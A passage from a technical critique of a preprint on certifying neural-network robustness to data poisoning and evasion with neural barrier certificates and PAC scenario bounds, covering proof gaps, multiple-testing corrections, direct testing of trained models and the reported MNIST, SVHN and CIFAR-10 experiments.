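$$0.9^{20} \times 0.05 + (1 - 0.9^{20})\,\delta \approx 0.006 + 0.878\,\delta.$$

This stays within 0.1 up to $\delta \approx 0.107$. The barrier's limit is 0.007 lower because it keeps the threshold safe forever, not just for 20 steps.

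### Where an untrained model belongs

Training in this example starts from thresholds with an accuracy of at least 95%, whereas an untrained neural network with ten classes has an accuracy of about 10%. If the threshold could start at 0.9, where accuracy is 60%, condition (1) would require $B(0.9) \le 0$ and condition (2) would require $B(0.9) > 0$, so no barrier could exist. Yet clean training from 0.9 reaches a safe threshold of about 0.549 after 20 steps.

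Taheri and colleagues deal with this by comparing the poisoned run with a clean run at the same step. Before training, both models perform at chance, so the degradation is close to zero and the initial vector counts as safe. But whether a vector is safe then depends on when it occurs. A vector with 10% accuracy is safe at the start of training and unsafe at the end, while a barrier that depends on $\theta$ alone gives it the same sign at every step. The difficulty is clearer when there are no clean data and the user sets a required accuracy instead, because an untrained model falls short of that accuracy.

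The induction holds if the unsafe set contains only vectors at which a poisoned run could end, and if no acceptable run passes through any of them. The theorem in the preprint refers to sets of terminal parameters, but the definition of $\Theta_u$ includes every vector outside $\Theta_s$. Under that definition, a successful run that goes from 10% to 95% accuracy may have to pass through the unsafe set.

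A barrier that also depends on time avoids the problem. In the example, let $B(\theta, t) = |\theta - 0.5| - c(t)$, where the tolerance $c(t)$ starts at 0.5 and is updated by $c(t+1) = 0.9\,c(t) + 0.1\,\delta$. If the threshold is within $c(t)$ of 0.5 at one step, it is within $c(t+1)$ of 0.5 at the next. After 20 steps the tolerance is about $0.061 + 0.878\,\delta$, which is below 0.1 for $\delta = 0.044$. This certifies a radius of 0.044 for training that starts from any threshold between 0 and 1, including thresholds that would be unsafe as final results.

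### Fitting the barrier to training runs

For a real network, Taheri and colleagues replace the hand-written barrier with a second neural network and train it on examples. To produce these, they carry out one training run for each of a series of evenly spaced budgets. Each run starts from a random initialisation and uses a training set with a perturbation of exactly the chosen size. At the end they measure the degradation, label the final parameter vector safe or unsafe, and keep the initial vector too. The MNIST network with the certified radius of 0.13 required 4,000 runs. They report that 1,000 are typically enough, and that adding more tends to improve the certificate.

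The same runs give the empirical radius. The preprint's text defines this as the largest size up to which all runs are safe, but its algorithm computes the largest size at which a run is safe. These can differ when accuracy fluctuates. If the runs at 0.10 and 0.14 are safe and the run at 0.12 is not, the radius is 0.10 by the text's definition, but the algorithm returns 0.14. The search for a certified radius then starts from 0.14.

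The barrier network has four to seven layers. Its hidden neurons are ReLU neurons, and its output neuron has no ReLU, so that the value can be negative. Its training loss has one term for each condition:

$$
\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{\theta_i \in I} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(B(\theta_i)\big)
+ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{\theta_i \in U} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-B(\theta_i)\big)
+ \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{\theta_i \in Z} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(B(f(\theta_i, D_i))\big).
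$$

Here $I$ is the set of sampled initial vectors, $U$ is the set of unsafe final vectors, and $Z$ is the set of all sampled vectors whose current barrier value is non-positive. $D_i$ is the poisoned dataset of run $i$. An initial vector with a barrier value of 0.3 breaks condition (1) and adds a penalty of 0.3, while one with $-0.3$ adds nothing. Dividing by the size of each set keeps the terms balanced, since the choice of $\alpha$ changes how many runs are unsafe.

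The third term requires one more training step from each vector in $Z$. Those vectors come from the beginning and end of the runs, so the loss does not test the steps in between, although the induction relies on them.

When the loss reaches zero, the barrier satisfies the conditions on the sampled vectors, unless the network outputs zero everywhere. Such a network also has zero loss, but it violates condition (2), which requires strictly positive values.

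When the system's equations are available, a training loss of zero can prove that the barrier is valid. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, compute the loss over whole sets of states and never underestimate a violation, so a loss of zero makes separate verification unnecessary. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) uses an intermediate approach, in which the loss depends on bounds on the barrier's values over a small box around each training point. Both methods work for systems with explicit equations. Taheri and colleagues evaluate their barrier only at individual vectors, which is all they can do if they treat the training process as a black box.

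The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) groups the ways of extending a barrier beyond its data into three families. The first uses scenario programs and PAC guarantees, as Taheri and colleagues do. The second relies on Lipschitz conditions, which limit how quickly a function can change between samples, and the third uses structural properties of the system.

### The margin and the search for a radius

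Taheri and colleagues then hold the barrier fixed and compute the margin $\eta$ on $N$ fresh scenarios, as the largest of the following values:

- $B(\theta)$ over the fresh initial vectors
- $-B(\theta)$ over the fresh unsafe final vectors
- $B(f(\theta, D))$ over the fresh vectors with $B(\theta) \le 0$

If $\eta$ is negative, all three conditions hold on the fresh sample with some room to spare.

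The one-parameter example shows why the room matters. The barrier $|\theta - 0.5| - 0.1$ has a margin of zero over all thresholds, because an unsafe threshold just above 0.6 gives a value just above zero. If we replace 0.1 by 0.098 and take $\delta = 0.08$, the three quantities are at most $-0.048$, $-0.002$ and $-0.0018$, so the margin is $-0.0018$. Multiplying the barrier by ten would multiply the margin by ten without changing which vectors count as reachable. The sign of the margin therefore matters, but its size means little unless we know the scale of the barrier.

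The search for the radius combines these parts:

1. Taheri and colleagues take the empirical radius as the first candidate.
2. They train the barrier on runs with perturbations up to the candidate radius. If the loss does not reach zero within a set number of attempts, they lower the candidate or add more runs.
3. They compute the margin on the fresh scenarios. If it is positive, they lower the candidate by a fixed step and try again.
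4. Once the margin is not positive, they report the candidate as the certified radius and use the sample-size formula to compute $\varepsilon$ from $N$.

The preprint gives both a short and a detailed listing of this procedure. The short listing draws new scenarios for each attempt, while the detailed one reuses a single set for all attempts. This reuse affects whether the stated confidence is correct.

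If no run is labelled safe, the certified radius is zero. If every run is labelled safe, the barrier has no unsafe vectors to train on, so Taheri and colleagues raise the required accuracy until some runs fail and the verification succeeds. They then use the resulting radius for the original, weaker requirement. This is valid because a radius that keeps accuracy above 90% also keeps it above 80%, but as a result the certified radius in their plots sometimes stays flat where the true radius may be growing.

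The main theorem requires a strictly negative margin on $N$ independent scenarios, with $N$ large enough for the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$. It then guarantees, with confidence at least $1-\beta$, that the loss of test accuracy is at most $\alpha$ for all perturbations up to the certified radius, with a violation probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The algorithm, however, also accepts a margin of zero, so a barrier that is zero everywhere would pass at any radius. This does not affect the preprint's main results, where the margins are all negative.

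### From the preprint to the 2026 papers

Before the approach was used on machine learning, Salamati and Lavaei (2021) combined a barrier with a robust program and a scenario program for randomly disturbed systems with unknown equations. With enough samples, they guarantee at a stated confidence that the solution of the scenario program also solves the robust program. Taheri and colleagues claim less, since their solution satisfies only the chance-constrained program.

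Taheri and Zamani, two of the preprint's four authors, had also worked on random systems. Their conference paper, *Neural Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Control Systems* (2025), is dated 9 December, about two weeks before the preprint. A journal version of the preprint, *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026), followed in the IEEE Open Journal of Control Systems. Taheri and Zamani's ICML paper of the same year also accounts for the randomness of training, which they say existing defences often overlook.

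Two training runs on identical data usually end at different parameters because the initialisation and batch order are random. The appendix of the December preprint describes training as a stochastic system, but its update rule has no noise term. Condition (3) must therefore hold for every batch that training might use. If one batch in a million can push the parameters across the barrier, no exact certificate exists, even though the final model would almost always be safe.

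### A barrier for random training

Taheri and Zamani write the update as $x(t+1) = f(x(t), D, w)$, where $x$ is the parameter vector and $w$ stands for all the randomness in the training pipeline. They ask for a radius at which the final model is safe with at least some target probability. Call this probability $q$, and let $T$ be the last step. Their barrier depends on both the parameters and the time, and the slides of their talk list three conditions:

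$$
\begin{aligned}
& B(x, 0) \le 1 - q && \text{for every initial } x,\\
& B(x, T) \ge 1 && \text{for every unsafe } x,\\
& \mathbb{E}\big[B(x^+, t) \mid x\big] \le B(x, t-1) && \text{for every } x \text{ and every permitted perturbation.}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x^+$ is the vector after one update from $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random $w$. The barrier may rise for some values of $w$, as long as it does not rise on average. The first and second conditions do not conflict for an untrained model, because the first applies at time 0 and the second at time $T$.

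The safety probability follows in two steps. First, applying the third condition repeatedly, from the last update back to the first, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x(T), T)] \le \mathbb{E}[B(x(T-1), T-1)] \le \dots \le \mathbb{E}[B(x(0), 0)] \le 1 - q.$$

The second step uses Markov's inequality. Let $Y$ be a random quantity that is never negative. Then $Y$ is always at least as large as the variable that equals 1 when $Y \ge 1$ and 0 otherwise. Taking averages gives $\mathbb{P}(Y \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[Y]$. With $Y = B(x(T), T)$, which is at least 1 whenever the final model is unsafe, this becomes

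$$\mathbb{P}(x(T) \text{ is unsafe}) \le \mathbb{P}(Y \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[Y] \le 1 - q.$$

The final model is therefore safe with probability at least $q$.

This argument requires $B$ to be non-negative, which is not among the three conditions on the slides. Without this requirement, the conclusion can be badly wrong. Suppose training lasts one step and the barrier starts at 0. With probability 0.9 the run ends at an unsafe vector where $B = 1$, and with probability 0.1 it ends at a safe vector where $B = -9$. The average final value is $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$, so the barrier does not rise on average and all three conditions hold with $q = 1$. The model would then be certified as safe with probability 1, even though it is unsafe with probability 0.9. A ReLU on the output of the barrier network would guarantee non-negative values.

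The slides also state the conclusion for $x(t)$, although the second condition restricts the barrier only at time $T$. The derivation therefore covers the final model, but not every intermediate one. This is enough for poisoning, because users deploy the final model.

*Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* uses a barrier that does not depend on time but may rise on average by up to a fixed amount $c$ per step. The failure probability is then at most the starting value plus $cT$. This is a special case of the conditions above, since adding $c\,(T-t)$ to such a barrier gives one that never rises on average. For a training run with 1,000 steps, $c$ would have to be below 0.001 for the bound to be informative. A general time-dependent barrier can follow the course of training more closely.

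The one-parameter model shows what radius such a barrier might give. Let training begin between 0.45 and 0.55 again and last for 20 steps, but let each step use a random batch. Suppose the mean of the batch differs from the mean of the whole training set by an error that averages zero and has a variance of at most 0.001. Writing $e = \theta - 0.5$, the average of $e^2$ after one step is at most $0.9\,e^2 + 0.1\,\delta^2 + 0.00001$. The function

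$$B(\theta, t) = 100\left[0.9^{\,20-t}\, e^2 + \big(1 - 0.9^{\,20-t}\big)\big(\delta^2 + 0.0001\big)\right]$$

is non-negative and does not rise on average. At step 20 it equals $100\,e^2$, which exceeds 1 for every unsafe threshold. At the start it is at most about $0.039 + 87.8\,\delta^2$. Setting this equal to $1-q$ gives a radius of about 0.026 for a safety probability of 90%, and about 0.072 for 50%.

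These radii are very conservative. At $\delta = 0.026$ the final threshold is on average at most 0.029 away from 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. It would have to deviate by roughly ten standard deviations to be unsafe, so the true failure probability is far below 10%. The looseness comes from the particular barrier, not from the three conditions. The conditions also hold for the function that gives, for each state and time, the highest probability of ending in the unsafe set that any attacker can achieve by choosing perturbations step by step. Its starting value is the exact worst-case failure probability for such an attacker. Computing this function for a neural network is infeasible, so the result depends on how closely the fitted barrier approximates it.

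Taheri and Zamani again represent the barrier by a neural network and use a scenario program for the PAC guarantee. Their certificate therefore has a third probability besides $\varepsilon$ and $1-\beta$, the target $q$, which concerns the randomness of training. Sampling is also harder than in the deterministic version because the third condition involves an average. One update from a parameter vector gives one value of the barrier, which may be above or below that average. To estimate the average, the tester has to repeat the update from the same vector with fresh randomness, and the guarantee must account for the estimation error.

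## Whether the stated confidence survives the procedure

In the proof by Taheri and colleagues, the bound of $\varepsilon$ applies to random pairs of one parameter vector and one perturbation, but their theorem concerns the final model. That model results from many updates, and the proof does not extend the bound from single pairs to whole training runs.

### From one update to a whole run

Suppose each update breaks condition (3) with probability 0.005. One pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images in batches of 60 takes 1,000 updates. Adding up the probabilities bounds the chance of at least one failure by 5, which is useless because any probability is at most 1. If the updates failed independently, the chance of getting through all 1,000 without a failure would be $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.7%. A single failure doesn't necessarily ruin the model, but the induction can't continue past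 it. To bring the sum down to 0.01, the tester would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001 per update, which takes about 921,000 clean samples at $\beta = 0.0001$.

Researchers studying PAC safety for randomly disturbed systems have addressed this compounding explicitly. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assume that the system's equations and the distribution of its disturbances are unknown, much as Taheri and colleagues do for training, and they claim safety only for the next step. They first bound the failure probability of a random pair of a state and a disturbance, then apply Markov's inequality. If a random pair fails with probability at most 0.005, then at most a tenth of the states can have a failure probability above 0.05, since otherwise the average would exceed $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$.

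Wu and colleagues suggest applying the one-step guarantee at each step while the system runs. They say this doesn't guarantee safety along every trajectory, and they consider such a guarantee infeasible for a black-box system. They also measure the share of bad states by volume, so a system could spend most of its time in bad states even if those states make up only a tenth of the volume. This is a serious concern for neural networks, because training steers the parameters into a tiny part of the parameter space.

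Longer guarantees need more knowledge. In their 2026 paper on finite-time safety, Wu and colleagues define safety over the whole run and assume that the update map is known, so that only the disturbances have to be sampled. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, make the same assumption and extend the guarantee to unlimited time. They use a function $h$ that must grow by a factor $\gamma > 1$ at every step until the system reaches a target set. Since $h$ cannot exceed some upper limit $H$, a system that starts at the value $h_0$ must reach the target within

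$$K = \lfloor \log_\gamma (H/h_0) \rfloor + 1$$

steps. With $\gamma = 1.1$ and $h_0 = H/10$, this is 25 steps. Each step succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ from every state in the certified set, so the system reaches the target with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^K$, or 88% for $\varepsilon = 0.005$. The target is a robust invariant set, which the system cannot leave under any permitted disturbance, so the probability stops shrinking once the system arrives. The confidence $1-\beta$ doesn't shrink with the number of steps either, because one sample supports the one-step bound for all states at once. Wu, Ong and Xue also prove that if the safe region contains no robust invariant set, the system eventually leaves the region with probability 1, wherever it starts.

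Poisoned training does not meet these assumptions. The update map has no usable formula, and the poisoned dataset stays the same throughout a run, whereas Wu, Ong and Xue assume a fresh, independent disturbance at each step. The tester can avoid both assumptions by treating a complete training run as one scenario and evaluating the barrier after every update. If $N$ runs pass at every step, the usual formula bounds the probability that a new run fails at any step, without compounding failure probabilities across steps.

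Taheri and colleagues instead check at most one update from the start and one from the end of each run. The one-parameter model, with a robust radius of about 0.107, shows what such a check can miss. Take the barrier $B(\theta) = |\theta - 0.5| - 0.1$ and let the attacker shift every input up by 0.2. The three quantities that determine the margin are then as follows:

- The initial thresholds lie within 0.05 of 0.5, so $B$ is at most $-0.05$.
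- After one update, the distance from 0.5 is at most $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.065$, so $B$ is at most $-0.035$.
- After 20 updates, the distance is at least 0.169. Every final model is unsafe and has a positive barrier value, as condition (2) requires.

The margin is $-0.035$, so the scenario program accepts a radius of 0.2 even though every run ended in failure. A run that starts at 0.5 crosses the barrier at the seventh update, which the checks did not cover. More generally, any function that is negative on untrained parameters and positive on trained ones can pass these checks at any radius if one update changes an untrained model only slightly.

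The full algorithm would not certify 0.2 in this example, because it never considers a candidate above the empirical radius. However, that protection comes from the runs that determined the empirical radius, which $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ do not describe. Taheri and colleagues could add the missing check without extra runs, since they already label each fresh run as safe or unsafe. They would only have to count every unsafe run within the candidate radius as a violation. Defining $f$ as a complete training run, rather than as one update as the preprint does, would have the same effect, because conditions (2) and (3) would then contradict each other for any unsafe run.

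The random version of the barrier by Taheri and Zamani also relies on a chain of updates. Capping their barrier at 1 doesn't break its conditions, so an update where the third condition fails can raise the barrier's average by at most 1. If the condition fails for a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that training visits over $T$ updates, the bound on the failure probability grows from $1-q$ to $1-q+T\varepsilon$. With 1,000 updates and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, the bound exceeds 1 and is again useless. A sampled check of this barrier therefore needs either a far smaller $\varepsilon$ per update or a test of complete runs.

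### The cost of searching for a radius

Taheri and colleagues compute $\varepsilon$ as if they had tested a single radius, but their algorithm lowers the candidate until one passes. Each bad candidate has a chance of up to $\beta$ of passing by luck. With $k$ candidates, the chance that the search ends in a false certificate can be as high as $k\beta$. To keep the overall chance at $\beta$, the tester has to allow only $\beta/k$ for each candidate, which gives

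$$\varepsilon = 1 - (\beta/k)^{1/N}.$$

For 20 candidates and 1,800 scenarios, $\varepsilon$ rises from 0.0051 to 0.0068. The increase is modest because $\varepsilon$ grows only with the logarithm of $k$. To keep $\varepsilon$ at 0.0051, the tester could accept 99.8% confidence instead of 99.99%, or use about 2,390 scenarios per candidate. With steps of 0.01, the search from 0.14 to 0.13 on MNIST would involve two candidates, and the search from 1.21 to 0.92 on SVHN would involve 30. With 700 scenarios, the SVHN network's $\varepsilon$ would rise from 0.013 to 0.018.

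A curve of certified radii requires a further correction. One plot in the preprint uses 20 accuracy thresholds, each with its own search. If each search tries 20 radii, there are 400 chances of a false certificate. Correcting for all 400, so that the 20 certificates hold simultaneously, gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0084 with 1,800 scenarios.

Wu and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier certification method that used the same $\beta$ at several stages of inference. They argue that the stages must share a single allowance for error, and they suggest using confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid no matter how often the data are examined.

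The preprint's detailed listing reuses one set of scenarios for all candidate radii, which is less harmful than it may seem. The barriers come from a separate set of training runs, so the barrier for each candidate radius does not depend on the fresh scenarios. Those scenarios only determine where the search stops, and the factor $k$ still covers the risk.

If the tester added the failed scenarios to the training data and fitted the barrier again, the new barrier would depend on the sample that is supposed to test it. For convex scenario programs, Wu and colleagues use the same bound on fitted coefficients as Kong and colleagues. With 1,800 scenarios and only 100 coefficients, the smallest $\varepsilon$ that bound allows is 0.12, and it does not cover the training of a neural barrier. Wu, Ong and Xue avoid a milder form of the problem by using two samples. They fix some auxiliary polynomials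 on one sample and certify on the other, so these polynomials add only one coefficient to the count.

Searching upwards would remove the factor $k$. Suppose the tester trains all the barriers first, tests the smallest radius, and moves to the next one only after a pass. The search can end in a false certificate only if the first bad candidate passes, and the chance of that is at most $\beta$. The tester can also use the same sample for every test, but one unlucky failure at a small radius ends the search.

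A larger correction may be needed if only some of the scenarios count. The scenario program in the preprint enforces its constraints only for perturbations up to the candidate radius. The formula needs no change if Taheri and colleagues draw all 1,800 scenarios within that radius, but they describe the fresh scenarios as coming from the same process as the training runs, which covers a range of budgets. For the MNIST network, that range must extend to at least 0.18, the empirical radius at 80% accuracy. If the budgets are spread evenly from zero, at most 1,300 of the 1,800 scenarios lie below the certified radius of 0.13. The correct $\varepsilon$ is then at least 0.0071, before any correction for the search.

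### Testing the trained models directly

A tester could also leave out the barrier. Suppose the tester fixes a radius, trains 1,800 models on independently poisoned datasets within it, and finds them all safe. The formula for clean trials again gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0051 with 99.99% confidence. This time the bound applies to the event that matters to the user, an unsafe final model, and it needs no argument about individual updates.

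The direct test also needs fewer training runs. For the MNIST network, Taheri and colleagues used 4,000 runs to fit the barrier and 1,800 more to check it. If a tester used all 5,800 runs for a direct test and every model was safe, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.0016, less than a third of the reported value. The direct test also tolerates a few failures. With three unsafe models out of 1,800, the binomial sum still gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0088. The preprint's experiments do not include this comparison, although the fresh runs already provide most of the data needed.

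The best defence of the barrier is that it could rule out a rare harmful dataset, which no number of successful training runs can do. This would require someone to prove the conditions between the sampled points, and the size of the margin matters for that proof. For the adjusted barrier $|\theta - 0.5| - 0.098$ with $\delta = 0.08$, the margin in condition (3) was $-0.0018$. Moving the current threshold by 0.002 changes the barrier value after the next update by at most $0.9 \times 0.002 = 0.0018$. Checking condition (3) at 49 thresholds spaced 0.004 apart, with the attacker's mean at each extreme, therefore proves it for every threshold and every permitted perturbation.

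With two parameters and the same spacing, the grid would have 2,401 points. The smallest network that Taheri and colleagues list has about 100,000 parameters, so a grid is infeasible. Other methods for covering the gaps between tested points require knowing something about the update rule, such as a limit on how quickly its output can change. Wu and colleagues note that existing methods for finite and infinite time typically need such constants. Someone who knows the training code might be able to supply them, but the certificate would then no longer treat training as a black box.

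An exact barrier would also cover an attacker who changes the data between updates, and it would cover any length of training if it does not depend on time. A direct test covers only the kind of attack and the length of training in the sampled runs, and so does a barrier checked only on sampled runs.

A fitted barrier could be more practical as an alarm during training, since evaluating it requires only the parameters, not test images. A tester would have to measure how often the alarm misses a run that ends badly, which again requires complete runs with known outcomes. For the certificate itself, the direct test gives a more relevant bound with fewer runs, as long as the guarantee rests on sampling alone.

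### The baseline during training

Taheri and colleagues compare a poisoned run with a clean run at the same step so that an untrained model counts as safe, but this baseline also makes the exact theorem stricter than necessary. Suppose a clean run reaches 80% accuracy after 100 updates and a poisoned run reaches only 50%, but both finish at 95%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the poisoned run is unsafe after 100 updates because its degradation is 0.3. The proof requires the run to stay in the safe set at every step, so it excludes an attack that only delays learning.

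The algorithm differs from the proof. Its detailed listing computes the empirical radius by comparing the final test accuracy with $\alpha$, and the appendix also describes $\alpha$ as an accuracy threshold. Under this fixed threshold, an untrained model is unsafe, so conditions (1) and (2) conflict. The conflict never appears in the data because the algorithm puts the untrained parameter vectors into the initial set without measuring their accuracy. The barrier then has to be negative on untrained models and positive on models that poisoning has ruined, although both may perform at chance. If an attack prevents learning so thoroughly that the parameters end near their starting point, the barrier has to change sign within a very small distance.

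The time-dependent barrier of Taheri and Zamani removes the difficulty, since it requires high values on the unsafe set only at the final time $T$. Accuracy before then doesn't matter, so a run that becomes accurate late can still pass. However, the guarantee applies only to a training run of exactly $T$ updates and doesn't cover the result of training for longer.

### What the parameters can reveal about evasion

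For evasion attacks, Taheri and colleagues label each cleanly trained model by its accuracy on perturbed test images. The label depends on both the model and the perturbation, but the barrier takes only the model's parameters as input.

Suppose clean training always produces models that tolerate test perturbations up to 0.1, and the tester draws perturbation sizes uniformly between 0 and 0.2. About half of the models are labelled unsafe, but only because they were tested above 0.1. Their parameters look no different from those of the other half. The same parameter vector could be labelled safe at 0.05 and unsafe at 0.15. A large barrier network might memorise the labels of its training vectors, but this would not help it predict the labels of new ones.

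A barrier can pass the sampled checks by being positive on every trained model, safe or unsafe, because the training loss has no term that requires the barrier to be negative on safe final vectors. Such a barrier only distinguishes trained models from untrained ones, so it contains no information about the size of perturbation a model can withstand. Any such information in the certified radius must come from the measured accuracies, through the empirical radius.

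Fixing the test radius $\delta'$ in advance can repair the exact argument. A parameter vector then counts as safe if no perturbation of the test set up to $\delta'$ causes too large a loss of accuracy. This is a property of the parameters alone, so a barrier could in principle show that clean training always ends at safe vectors. Taheri and colleagues assert in their proof that the final parameters remain safe for all permitted test perturbations, and that assertion makes sense under this definition.

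The labels do not prove that a model is safe. Each model is tested on a perturbation from one attack, such as PGD or AutoAttack (a standard collection of attacks). If the attack succeeds, the model is unsafe at that perturbation size, but it may be unsafe even if the attack fails. Labelling a model safe with certainty would require a worst-case certificate for that model, which would already establish what the barrier was meant to establish.

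Sampling can support a narrower claim about the training recipe. Suppose a tester trains 1,500 models on clean data, attacks each with the same procedure at size $\delta'$, and finds that all of them keep the required accuracy. Then, with 99.99% confidence, a new model from the same recipe will keep that accuracy under the same attack with probability at least 0.994. A single model that is already trained has fixed parameters, so its barrier has only one value, and the tester has to vary the model's inputs to learn about its tolerance.

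The later papers differ on whether they include evasion. The title of the 2026 journal version by Taheri and colleagues still mentions evasion attacks, while the ICML abstract by Taheri and Zamani describes a certificate for the final parameters under poisoning. A barrier on parameters suits poisoning better because poisoning, unlike evasion, changes the training path.

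## What it means not to know the architecture

Taheri and colleagues call their method model-agnostic, and Taheri and Zamani use the same word for the 2026 version with random training. The word is accurate in that neither the proof nor the sample-size formula has a term for the network's depth, its width or the optimiser. It does not follow that one certificate covers several architectures, or that the certifier needs no access to the training pipeline.

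### What the procedure uses

According to the preprint's appendix, a certificate relies only on the parameter vectors that appear during training under permitted perturbations, and on a test of whether each final model is accurate enough. A tester could therefore use the same certification code for a convolutional network trained with Adam and a fully connected one trained with plain gradient descent, changing only the length of the barrier's input.

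Other sampled guarantees share this property. The number of samples Blohm and colleagues need does not depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or the learning algorithm. A barrier has this property only if the tester fits and checks it on separate runs. Wu and colleagues note that, for barriers fitted and checked on the same sample, their method based on the VC dimension typically needs more samples than the scenario approach.

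The preprint opens with a question about "any ML model", but its method applies only to models trained by gradient-based updates. A decision tree grows by adding branches, so it has no fixed-length parameter vector to use as the barrier's input. The direct test, which involves training many models on poisoned data and counting the unsafe ones, also works for trees, so it is more model-agnostic than the barrier.

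### One certificate for each training recipe

The fully connected MNIST network in the preprint takes 784 pixel values and has layers of 512, 256, 128 and 10 neurons. With one weight per connection and one bias per neuron, it has 567,434 parameters. Adding one neuron to the first layer adds 784 incoming weights, 256 outgoing weights and a bias, so the parameter vector grows by 1,041 entries and no longer fits the old barrier.

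Replacing one type of neuron with another can leave the vector's length unchanged. The old barrier then still returns a number for the new network, but nothing links that number to the new network's accuracy. Changing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 doesn't change the architecture, but it does change the distribution of final vectors, so the sampled bound no longer applies. A certificate therefore applies only to one complete training and testing setup, including the architecture, the optimiser and its settings, the number of updates, the training data and the way the tester generates perturbations.

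A tester can extend the recipe to several architectures by picking one at random in each scenario and testing the final models directly. Suppose there are five equally likely architectures and all 1,800 runs end safely. The overall violation probability is then at most 0.0051 with 99.99% confidence, but if all the failures came from one architecture, that architecture could fail with probability up to 0.026. Testing each architecture separately with 360 runs gives a bound of 0.025 at the same confidence per test, so mixing them doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to bound each architecture's failure probability.

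Ignoring the architecture also makes the barrier harder to fit. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, changes the network's parameter vector but not the function it computes. A layer of 128 neurons has about $10^{215}$ orderings, and the usual random initialisation makes them all equally likely. A barrier designed for this architecture could treat all these orderings as the same network, but a barrier that receives only a list of numbers has to learn that they are equivalent from a few thousand examples.

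### Access to the training pipeline

Someone who can only query a finished model cannot carry out this certification, because the certifier has to start training thousands of times from fresh initialisations and read out every parameter at the beginning and end of each run. Condition (3) also requires running one more update from many of these parameter vectors. The detailed algorithm takes clean training and test sets as inputs because the tester needs data to perturb.

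In their discussion of related work, Taheri and colleagues claim only that their method needs no special access "beyond standard gradient information". Their main attack, PGD, uses the gradients of the model it attacks. The scenarios therefore depend partly on the architecture, even though the barrier does not use it.

The separation could still help with an audit, because a company could train the models itself and give an auditor only the parameter vectors and test results, without revealing its code. But the auditor would have to trust that the company had handed over every run. If a recipe fails in a tenth of all runs, the company could do about 2,000 runs, discard the 200 or so failures, and use the 1,800 successes to obtain an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, even though the true violation probability is 0.1. An auditor could prevent this by choosing the random seeds in advance and repeating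 a few of the runs, but that again requires access to the pipeline.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* gives provable guarantees without changing the model or the learning algorithm, but its method requires knowledge of both. Taheri and colleagues consider this a limitation because such certificates are tied to particular architectures and training setups.

### The experiments

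Taheri and colleagues tested 20 configurations, 13 with poisoning attacks and seven with evasion attacks, all at 99.99% confidence. They used three kinds of network:

- multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer
- convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image
- ResNet18, a deeper convolutional network with shortcuts between layers

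The optimisers were gradient descent (GD) on the full training set, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on random batches, and Adam. The listed architectures have from about 0.1 million to 11 million parameters, but none of the 20 configurations uses the smallest, LeNet, so the smallest certified network has about 0.6 million.

The table shows the main results for poisoning. Certified accuracy is the clean accuracy minus $\alpha$. Each $\varepsilon$ is $1-\beta^{1/N}$, where $N$ is the number of runs used for the check.

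| Setting | Runs for barrier + check | Certified accuracy | Empirical radius | Certified radius | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN, SGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 4,000 + 1,800 | 90% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.0051 |
| | | 80% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.0051 |
| SVHN, ResNet18, Adam, $\ell_2$ | 3,000 + 700 | 75% | 1.21 | 0.92 | 0.0131 |
| | | 60% | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.0131 |
| SVHN, MLP, SGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 4,000 + 1,500 | 80% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.0061 |
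| | | 60% | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.0061 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, Adam, $\ell_2$ | 2,000 + 600 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.0152 |
| | | 60% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.0152 |

Radii in different norms are not comparable. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of an SVHN image, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.92 allows each value to change by about 0.017. The MLP's $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.23 allows every value to change by up to 0.23, for a total $\ell_2$ norm of up to 12.7. This does not make the MLP more robust than the ResNet, because the attacks also differed. The ResNet's attack applied PGD to 90% of the training images, while the MLP's was a backdoor attack, which plants a trigger pattern, on 10% of them.

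The MNIST CNN and the MNIST MLP, both trained with SGD and attacked with PGD in $\ell_\infty$, are the only two configurations that differ just in architecture and in the number of scenarios in the check. No pair isolates the optimiser. The experiments show that the procedure runs on a range of networks, but they provide little evidence about how the choice of network affects the radius.

The values of $\varepsilon$ in the preprint's main table match the formula when truncated. The table of experimental settings gives 0.015 for the SVHN ResNet instead of 0.013. The higher value would be right for 600 scenarios, but both tables list 700.

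The tables also differ on the optimiser for the SVHN MLP. The main table lists SGD, and the settings table lists GD with a learning rate of 0.1. This matters more than the mismatch in $\varepsilon$, because the optimiser is part of the recipe the certificate applies to.

### Why the certified and empirical radii are close

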